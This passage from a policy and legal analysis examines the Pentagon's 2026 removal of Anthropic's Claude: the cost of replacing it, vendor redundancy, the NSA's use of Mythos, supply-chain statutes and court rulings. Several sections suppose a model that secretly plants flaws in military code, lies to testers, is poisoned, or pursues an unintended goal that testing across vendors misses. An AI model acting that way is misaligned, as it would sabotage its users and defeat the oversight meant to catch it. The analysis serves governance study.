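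The removal may not have been complete. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began using Mythos in April, after Hegseth had declared his decision final. It is unclear whether the October statement covered that work.

### What the switch cost and what it brought

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a total cost. Saunders called the expense of replacing the models substantial and said the department would also lose productivity. In March an official said staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, which Claude had been doing for them. Programmers lost Claude Code, which they had used widely. A senior official acknowledged their frustration but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

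Claude's main task in the war was to sift through intelligence reports, pick out patterns and summarize them faster than an analyst could, a source familiar with its military use told CBS News. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days probably describes the opening of the campaign, which would mean the 38 days ended in early April. He had said in mid-March that the transition was still more than a month from starting, so the phase-out left Claude in place for the heaviest bombing, and other models took over later. The case is good evidence of how hard it is to replace a model with a similar one, but much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to fight without any frontier model, because the Pentagon never tried.

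Michael says the switch left users better off. He told reporters in September that military staff on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. But he was not a neutral judge, since he had led the negotiations and written the memo that justified the designation. The official who described the comparison among power users declined to share measurements or interim rankings. In March, a contractor had called Claude the best of the models and complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Michael may still be right, because competitors had released better models by September, while the copy of Claude on the classified networks could not improve unless the Pentagon approved a new one.

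A U.S. official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, which couldn't access the official's inbox or let outside software call its models. Claude would have faced similar restrictions there, so the comparison is not a good measure of what the Pentagon gave up.

The clearest gain from removing Claude was a choice of suppliers. Michael told Fortune (2026) in March that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded," partly because its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers, and that he now wanted every company on the same terms. Six months later he said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. By contrast, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because no part of its work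 depended on a single model supplier, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

### Why the Pentagon gave it up

The Pentagon withdrew a model that its forces were using in a war, and its officials accepted the consequences, because of contract terms and distrust of the supplier. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its products introduced national-security risks. In his memo, Michael attributed the growing risk to Anthropic's terms of service, its hostility in the press, and an "approval role" in operations that he said the company had demanded. He also warned that Anthropic might tamper with the model, but this was a suspicion about the company, and neither official presented evidence that Claude had pursued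 goals of its own.

The Pentagon's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The department left Claude in a targeting platform for months after formally finding that it endangered national security. The California court concluded that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage, and cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which said, "I think we are very close here." Officials may instead have distrusted Claude and needed it anyway, in which case the argument from dependence describes those months fairly well, but the court's reading fits the evidence better. Either way, the department kept the model running until a substitute was ready, and it might do the same with a model it had better reason to suspect.

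Anthropic itself raised the clearest doubt about Claude's behavior. Amodei warned that the model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and might gather more information on Americans than anyone had asked for, which is close to a concern about alignment. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but refused to let a supplier veto military operations, and he pointed out that other companies had never raised such concerns. It is reasonable for a military to insist on deciding who gives the orders. But Anthropic had cautioned its customer about its own product and then lost the business, partly because it did so in public. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions threatened to chill debate among the people best placed to understand how the technology could go wrong.

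## Can an agency that buys from several companies drop any one model?

The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Claude by buying from several AI companies. "I need redundancy," Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in March. He traced the idea to the January raid in Venezuela. After the raid, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Michael took it as a threat to the Pentagon's access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he imagined the model refusing a request in the middle of the next operation and warned Hegseth that the department had no alternative.

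In September Michael gave a reason unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. Vincent reported that he told reporters the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model," because the lead changes every month, perhaps every week, and that model might have fallen behind. By then the classified-network agreements had brought in eight companies. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had also given agencies 120 days to change their buying processes so they could quickly take on advanced models from multiple vendors.

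Neither of Michael's reasons concerns a model that pursues the wrong goals. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, described the policy in the Council on Foreign Relations article as a hedge that keeps any one company from becoming a choke point. He also wrote that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" the technology as a whole. Whether the hedge would help an agency that doubted a model's alignment depends on how easily the agency could replace the model and whether the replacement has the same fault.

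### What makes a model replaceable

An office can change models with little work if its programs send their requests through a common interface, a layer of software that accepts the same kind of request whichever model handles it. Engineers then change a setting instead of rewriting each program. The office also has to keep its documents, instructions and records in a form that any model can read. NSPM-11 requires defense and intelligence chiefs to set up shared exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several separately secured networks.

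Security approval takes longer, so an agency has to approve a spare model before it needs one. ChatGPT and Grok took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil. The Pentagon integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, an official told the New York Times (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). Google was already a supplier, which probably explains much of the difference. In May the War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock," meaning dependence on a single company.

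Prompts and agents are harder to move. When the Pentagon had its heavy users compare models, the users had to word their requests differently for each one. Differences between models matter more for an agent, because each of its many steps depends on the one before. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the agent cannot correct its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about two-thirds of such tasks, while a model at 98 percent finishes fewer than half. Two models that seem nearly equal in conversation may therefore perform very differently as agents, and an office that changes models has to test the whole agent again.

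Michael said that ChatGPT and Grok "each have different attributes depending on the mission." If every office picks the model that suits it best, the department will have several suppliers, but each office will still depend on one. Redundancy requires keeping a second model ready for the same job, which takes staff who practice on a model they like less and computing power that officials already describe as scarce.

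Even if the Pentagon buys models from several companies, each of its contractors can build its product around a single one. In August 2026, about a month after telling contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, the Air Force told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove the products for now. A Pentagon official described the pause as temporary and the removal order as absolute.

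### The NSA and Mythos

Having contracts with several companies doesn't help much when one model can do something that no other can. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months after its break with the Pentagon. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organizations because it considered a wider release too dangerous. The Pentagon had just barred itself from buying the model, and a former official told the New York Times that "panic set in."

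The same month, Axios' *Scoop* cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. One said others in the department were using it too. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, though most organizations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters reported in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* that it could not immediately verify the account.

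Officials have since acknowledged the use, mostly anonymously. In May Michael repeated that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor, but he put Mythos in "a different category" and said the whole government would use it to find and patch vulnerabilities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (Paganini 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). By August officials had told the New York Times that the NSA had permission to use versions of the model on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

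These accounts don't establish whether Mythos has taken part in live operations, how widely the rest of the department used it, or whether the NSA's permission to use it continued after the Pentagon removed Anthropic's products. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), a U.S. official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized security test.

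The NSA adopted Mythos after the Pentagon had blacklisted its maker, because it wanted an ability it could not get elsewhere. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos, and a recently departed official said that shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament." Giving up a model can therefore be a large loss even before an agency depends on it, if officials measure that loss against what rival states may soon have. The same ability increases the harm a misaligned model could do, since the NSA was using Mythos to probe the networks it most needs to protect.

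NSPM-11 gave agencies a formal way to make such exceptions. It requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. An agency head may waive this requirement for up to one year for mission-critical work, among other reasons, but must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* interprets the waiver as covering the NSA's use of Mythos, although the memorandum names no company.

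It is hard to say how long Mythos had no equal. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and Michael predicted that Google and xAI would follow with their own models. The NSA was still using Mythos in August, perhaps because the alternatives were weaker or because it wanted more than one model.

The government briefly cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 in June. After the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to the model on June 12, Anthropic had to pull it back, and some NSA analysts learned a week later that they would lose it. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. By the end of the month, Anthropic was restoring access for selected organizations with the government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The Commerce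 Department then moved to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). So the government can take its best hacking tool away from its own analysts, at least for a couple of weeks. But the order was about foreigners' access, and the NSA's loss looks like a side effect that officials were reluctant to repeat.

The Pentagon kept its public position throughout. In early September, a senior official reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The NSA's exception is evidence that a model's unique ability can outweigh a formal finding of danger. It is weaker evidence of how the agency would respond to a warning that the model itself was misaligned, because the Pentagon's stated objection was to the company.

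### Faults that several models share

Suppose an agency buys three models that are equally good at the job, each with a 10 percent chance of a hidden serious flaw. These numbers are illustrative. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that all three models are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that most of the risk comes from a shared cause, such as a training method that all three companies use, and that this cause has an 8 percent chance of producing a flaw in all three models. If it does not, each model has about a 2.2 percent chance of a flaw of its own, which keeps the total for each model at 10 percent. The chance that all three are flawed is now about 8 percent, eighty times as high as before.

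| Illustrative chance that... | Independent flaws | Mostly shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| one particular model is flawed | 10% | 10% |
| at least one of the three is flawed | 27% | 14% |
| all three are flawed | 0.1% | 8% |
| a second model is flawed, if the first is | 10% | 80% |

If flaws are independent, an agency that buys three models has a 27 percent chance of owning at least one flawed model, compared with 10 percent if it buys only one. But it will almost certainly also have a sound model to turn to. If the flaws share a cause, the agency loses most of that benefit. Testing one model at a time could not distinguish the two cases, because each model is equally likely to be flawed in both.

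Models from different companies may share some flaws, because the companies train them on overlapping text with broadly similar methods. The agent that learned to run to the right because its coin was always there would probably have learned the same thing at any company that used the same course. The government's own testing could add to the problem. NSPM-11 calls for standardized methods of testing AI across the national-security agencies. This should make models easier to compare, but a test that misses a flaw in one model may miss the same flaw in another.

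The Pentagon's users found enough differences between the models to show that they are not copies of one another. But models with different styles and skills can still have the same misplaced goal.

Comparing the models' answers, as Lauren Kahn suggested, is a good way to catch a mistake that only one of them makes. If all three make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it, and an analyst may trust the wrong answer more because the models agree.

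### Does a spare model make a warning easier to heed?

An agency can more readily drop a model with a flaw confined to one company if it has a spare from another. An official weighing only security should drop a model when the expected harm from keeping it, *p* × *H* (the probability of harm times its size), is greater than *C*, the loss from dropping it. Suppose, only as an illustration, that the harm would be 1,000 units and the loss of an agency's only model would be 100. The official should then drop the model once the probability of harm passes 10 percent. If a spare reduces the loss to 10 units, the threshold falls to 1 percent. An adviser's estimate of 5 percent would therefore justify dropping the model only at the agency with a spare.

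That calculation leaves out the chance that the replacement is also flawed. Suppose investigators have confirmed a serious flaw in the first model. If the two models' flaws are independent, the replacement has a 10 percent chance of being flawed too, and switching cuts the expected harm from 1,000 units to 100. If the flaws mostly share a cause, the chance is 80 percent, and switching cuts the expected harm only to 800. Switching is worthwhile in both cases, even after subtracting the 10 units lost by switching. But in the second case, the agency would appear to have dealt with the warning while 80 percent of the expected harm remained.

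Officials who receive a warning therefore need to know what caused the flaw as well as which model has it. Michael worried that a rogue developer at a supplier might "poison the model" so that it failed or ignored instructions. If investigators found that this had happened, switching to another company would be a good solution. If they traced the flaw to a training method that the whole industry uses, the agency would have to limit or stop using all its models, and having contracts with several companies would not make either much easier.

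Suppliers may also be less likely to warn an agency about faults if it can easily switch to another supplier. Under NSPM-11, no company may be able to disable a model that national-security staff depend on or materially change it without the government's approval, so a supplier that discovers a fault can do little except report it. If the supplier knows the Pentagon has seven others ready, it has a commercial reason to understate the fault or to wait until it can offer a corrected version. Hiding a fault is also risky, because the agency can punish concealment just as quickly and competitors gain by exposing it. An agency could encourage early reports by promising that a supplier who makes one will keep its contract while it trains a replacement model.

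## Which laws can keep a model available or take it away?

At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth threatened both to force Anthropic to supply Claude and to shut the company out of defense work. Each threat rested on a statute, though Congress wrote neither statute with AI models in mind. An official who receives a warning about a model could use these powers and several others. They differ in who may use them, what that person must first determine, and whether they affect a copy of the model that an agency already has.

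### Holding on to a model

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Presidents have delegated this power to cabinet secretaries, and the Pentagon uses it routinely for ordinary military purchases. The official need only consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and the company capable of filling it. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

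The Pentagon already had Claude, but Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply it without its last two restrictions. An order to do that would have been harder to enforce than one that only put the Pentagon ahead of other customers. Commerce Department regulations generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for military customers, so its terms were negotiable. Hegseth chose the ban three days later, so no court had to decide.

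The Act could matter more if a supplier wanted to retire a model because of a fault, since the government might order the supplier to keep hosting or supporting it. The Act also shields companies from liability for damages that result from obeying such an order, so a supplier would have less reason to resist.

The "all lawful uses" clause is a contract term and requires no finding. A supplier that signs gives up its right to object to a legal use, but the clause alone does not oblige the supplier to renew the contract or deliver the next version. The clause also does not change the model's training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial Claude in 2025.

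An agency's access to a model is most secure when it has a copy, because it can keep running the copy without a court order. If the license expired and the Pentagon kept using the model, a federal statute (28 U.S.C. 1498) would let the copyright owner sue for reasonable compensation, but not for an order to stop. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. A supplier could also sue for breach of contract, but the remedy would normally be money rather than the return of its model.

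Correcting a model requires broader rights than running it. The Pentagon normally buys commercial software under the same license as other customers, unless it negotiates broader rights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the department's strategies for acquiring rights in AI systems as conflicted. An agency with an ordinary license may be allowed to use a faulty model for years but have neither the right nor the training data to retrain it.

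### What a supplier can do by itself

Microsoft's action against Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, is the clearest example of a supplier ending access on its own. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. After The Guardian reported in August 2025 on the phone calls the unit had stored, Microsoft reviewed its own business records, which it said it could do without reading the customer's data. In late September, without needing a finding by a government or a court, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

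The cut-off came about seven weeks after the first report and was narrow, leaving Microsoft's other contracts with Israel in place. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of that first report. A cut-off does much less harm to a customer that can switch to another provider.

Google built software to identify objects in drone footage under an early contract for Project Maven, the program that preceded the Maven Smart System. After its employees objected, the company decided not to renew the contract. Letting a contract run out avoids a breach, but it gives the customer months to prepare and leaves the current work in place.

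Stopping in the middle of a contract is riskier. Standard federal contracts require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, so a company that stops work over a safety concern may have to pay damages. If agencies also carry out NSPM-11's rule against suppliers disabling models, an American supplier could not do to the Pentagon what Microsoft did to Unit 8200, even for a good reason.

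### Dropping a model without accusing its maker

The standard termination-for-convenience clause lets a contracting officer end a federal contract whenever that is in the government's interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The government pays for finished work and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profits the supplier expected to make. Courts rarely overturn such decisions unless the supplier can show bad faith or an abuse of discretion.

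A contracting officer may also pause work by issuing a stop-work order. Under the standard clause, the order lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must cancel it, end the work or agree on an extension. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, issued such orders to Anthropic in early March. An agency's security officials can also withdraw the approval a system needs to run on the agency's networks, even if a copy of the model is already installed there.

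The government kept these powers despite Anthropic's lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an injunction in March that left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, and her August ruling left it free to end its contracts lawfully. In the summer the government argued that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

The government objected that ending its own contract with Anthropic would not remove Claude from the products of Palantir and other contractors. Lin replied that the memo justifying the designation had not mentioned this problem, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Those rules apply to subcontracts above $45,000 and exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so the government's objection had some merit for ordinary commercial Claude. But the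 Pentagon could also have written a prohibition into its contracts one at a time, with more paperwork.

### Two laws against supply-chain sabotage

Hegseth chose a harsher route on March 3, when he designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. The company had to sue twice because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Congress wrote the older law in 2010 out of concern that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon to attack. In 2018 it passed the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which gave similar powers to agencies across the government.

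| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" | The same first two, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
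| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Reach | National security systems and certain items that go into them | Information technology that the agency or its contractors use for its work |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Both statutes regulate purchasing. An agency head can exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts, but neither law shuts down a model that is already running. The Pentagon's chief information officer addressed models already in use in her removal memos.

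### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the law to cover "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." A supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or stubbornly insisting on a clause. Otherwise, the secretary could apply the label to any company he found difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into the law would have no effect.

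She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The six letters he sent to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, and he dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

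The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic answered that it had no access to the installed copy. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from updates, and by the summer the government argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

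She concluded that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The same two restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded supply-chain concern, and Michael's memo had held the company's hostility in the press against it. Anthropic also had a Fifth Amendment right to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, and it got neither.

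The ruling also covered the wider bans, including Hegseth's post forbidding every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed that ban and did not defend it. Lin ruled more narrowly against President Trump's order. She rejected the claim that he had exceeded his powers, because Anthropic had named no constitutional limit he had clearly crossed. But she held that the Treasury, the State Department and six other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they carried out a retaliatory order without giving Anthropic a hearing.

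### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, after weighing a limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing military technology in wartime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the April order.

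Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Their reasoning rests on Anthropic's training of Claude to follow a written set of principles and refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had then arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

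The definition begins with sabotage and malice, but the majority held that the other verbs in the list require no bad intent. It took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skillfully and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. It therefore said a court should look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes this passage.

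Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same methods of statutory interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to count as a manipulator. A case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly describes her as arguing that Anthropic fit the definition. She did not address the free speech question because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation.

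Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, and "any person" is broader than "an adversary," which helps the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and readers usually take a general word at the end of a list to mean more of the same kind. Henderson's reading also fits a supply-chain security law better, because a buyer who dislikes an openly stated contract term can refuse to sign. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

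The best argument for the majority is practical. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can endanger an operation without intending sabotage. That is a fair point about a model running on the supplier's own servers, but it is weaker for Claude on classified networks, where Anthropic could not switch it off. The refusals that Katsas described came from training, while the two limits in dispute were contract terms.

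The judges also disagreed about why Anthropic was excluded. Katsas found no link between its advocacy and its exclusion, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a $200 million agreement, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin noted that the threat of a designation first appeared after the dispute became public. Her account explains more of the record, including Michael's complaints about the press and his email that a deal was close. Katsas's account is simpler, since the refusal to sign was certainly the immediate trigger.

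The majority accepted that the Pentagon had informed Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object afterwards. But Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it received the formal determination on March 19, 16 days after Hegseth signed it.

The two rulings are at least formally compatible because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under section 4713, but it can't rely on section 3252 or on Hegseth's wider boycott. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction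 to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. ruling. An appeal against a preliminary injunction usually becomes moot after a final judgment, so overturning the August ruling would take a new appeal.

### Presidential orders and emergency powers

A president can tell agencies to stop using a model without making any formal finding, and Trump did so in a social media post. No other power works as fast or covers as many agencies. Lin's ruling leaves this power largely intact, because the fault she found was that Trump used it to punish a critic. An order to stop using a model because it might be unsafe would not have that fault, if that was the president's real reason.

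Emergency economic powers are poorly suited to blocking an American model. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president may then block dealings in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The act could therefore be used against a foreign supplier, but not against a US company that sells a flawed model to a US agency.

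Export controls also have foreign targets, but the Commerce Department's June order caused parts of the NSA to lose access to Mythos 5. A comment in Just Security called the episode "further evidence" that companies need more stable regulation.

An order to a supplier cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, though an agency that doubts the model can still delete its own copy. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

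### When the maker is trusted and the model is not

The situation that matters most for unverified alignment is one where the Pentagon has good reason to think that a model pursues a goal nobody gave it, but no reason to doubt the company that trained it. The table applies the supply-chain definitions to this and some similar cases, using the judges' stated readings. No court has ruled on any of these cases except the second.

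| What went wrong | Section 3252, as Lin reads it | Section 4713, as the majority reads it | Section 4713, as Henderson reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign spy service tampers with a trusted company's training data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The company openly limits what the model will do | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Training accidentally gives the model the wrong goal | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
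| The model itself secretly inserts flaws into code it writes | Probably not covered | Arguable | Probably not covered |

In the first case, the company can be innocent, because both laws concern the risk that someone, not necessarily the supplier, will tamper with a system. An agency could therefore exclude a trusted company's model after a hostile state had poisoned it.

The last case, a model that hides flaws in military software, comes closest in substance to what Congress feared. Hiding those flaws is sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word, but the model is neither "an adversary" as Congress used the term nor, in law, "any person." An official would have to trace the act to a human being or a company, and if the misalignment was accidental, nobody intended the sabotage.

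The majority's reading might extend that far. If manipulating a design only means arranging it skillfully, every company manipulates its model by training it, and a court that ignores motive might not care that the bad result was an accident. The judges showed some sympathy for this argument at the May hearing. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable." But the argument is too broad, because every frontier model is a black box. If unpredictability were enough, the Pentagon could exclude every frontier supplier, including those it signed up in May.

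The majority's reading also has an awkward effect on safety work. Katsas cited Anthropic's training of Claude to follow a set of principles as one of the restrictions that made it a risk. A company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and says so therefore gives the government evidence for a designation, while a company that hasn't noticed its model has picked up a bad goal does not. A supplier with doubts about its own product might reasonably leave them out of a contract.

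However, an agency in this position does not need the supply-chain laws to stop using a model. It can pause the work, end the contract for convenience or withdraw the model's approval to run on its networks, all without accusing the maker of anything. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed after the hearing that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels but instead invoked a rarely used statute.

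These ordinary powers don't make one agency's doubts about a model binding on the others. If the Air Force quietly ended a contract because its testers had caught a model lying, the NSA could go on using the same model and might never learn why the contract ended. The 2018 act allows orders that remove a product from systems across the government, but these depend on the same definition of supply-chain risk and would run into the same difficulty. That leaves the president, who can order every agency to stop using the model but has no legal duty to do so, whatever the testers find. An official who wanted to keep the model would hardly need a legal power, since the copy would already be running.

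## Do civilian AI safety rules cover national-security uses?

An agency needs no special law to drop a suspect model, but nothing requires it to do so. Civilian AI rules do require some developers and users to test an AI system before anyone relies on it, monitor it, and stop using it if they cannot control the risk. All the main rules exclude national security, though the exclusions differ in scope.

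### Where the civilian rules stop

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the user, so it covers private contractors doing defense work as well as armies. Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the act, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is better suited to governing military force.

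The word "exclusively" matters because frontier models have many kinds of customers. A company that sells one system for both defense and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but a defense ministry can use that system for defense without following the Act's rules for users. If a police force borrows a military system for ordinary police work, the police must ensure that it complies.

The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, and the exclusion mentions only systems. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Recital 110 includes misalignment among those risks, describing it as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent." Mistral sells its models to the public as well as to the French forces, so having a military customer doesn't exempt it from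 these duties. The duties probably wouldn't apply to a model that a company trained for one defense ministry and sold to nobody else.

The EU AI Act's national-security exclusion, settled in the last stage of negotiations, may turn out narrower than it looks. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that it fits badly with earlier rulings of the EU's highest court. In 2020 that court held that a government requiring phone companies to hand over data cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The article also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A counterterrorism unit may work on both in one investigation.

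The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it that day. The convention requires its members to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it does not cover national defense. Countries may also choose not to apply it to national security, provided that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

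The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI's output is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and ensure that a person can intervene. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

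M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. The legal definition of these systems, which the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarizes, includes those used for intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons. It also includes systems critical to a military mission, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll and logistics. Much of the Pentagon's paperwork on GenAI.mil therefore probably falls under the civilian rules, although few of those tasks would count as high-impact. The rules do not cover targeting or intelligence analysis, where a bad answer can kill people.

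### What applies instead

Presidential directives and the Pentagon's own policies govern the exempt uses. A president or defense secretary can change these rules without asking Congress, and the current administration has changed most of them this year.

| Document | Testing | Waiver | Shutdown | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 framework (no longer in force) | Required for high-impact uses | An agency's AI chief could waive the safeguards | No high-impact use without the safeguards or a waiver | Covered in the accompanying memorandum's tests of new models |
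| Directive 3000.09 on weapons (2023) | Required for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review | Operators must have a way to deactivate the weapon | Indirectly, through tests for unexpected behavior |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Listed among barriers to speed | A board can waive any rule that is not in a statute | None | Accepted as the smaller risk |
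| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Voluntary, for hacking ability | None needed | None | None |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Required | Up to a year, for dealing with a barred company | None for a faulty model | Indirectly, by requiring "steerable" systems |

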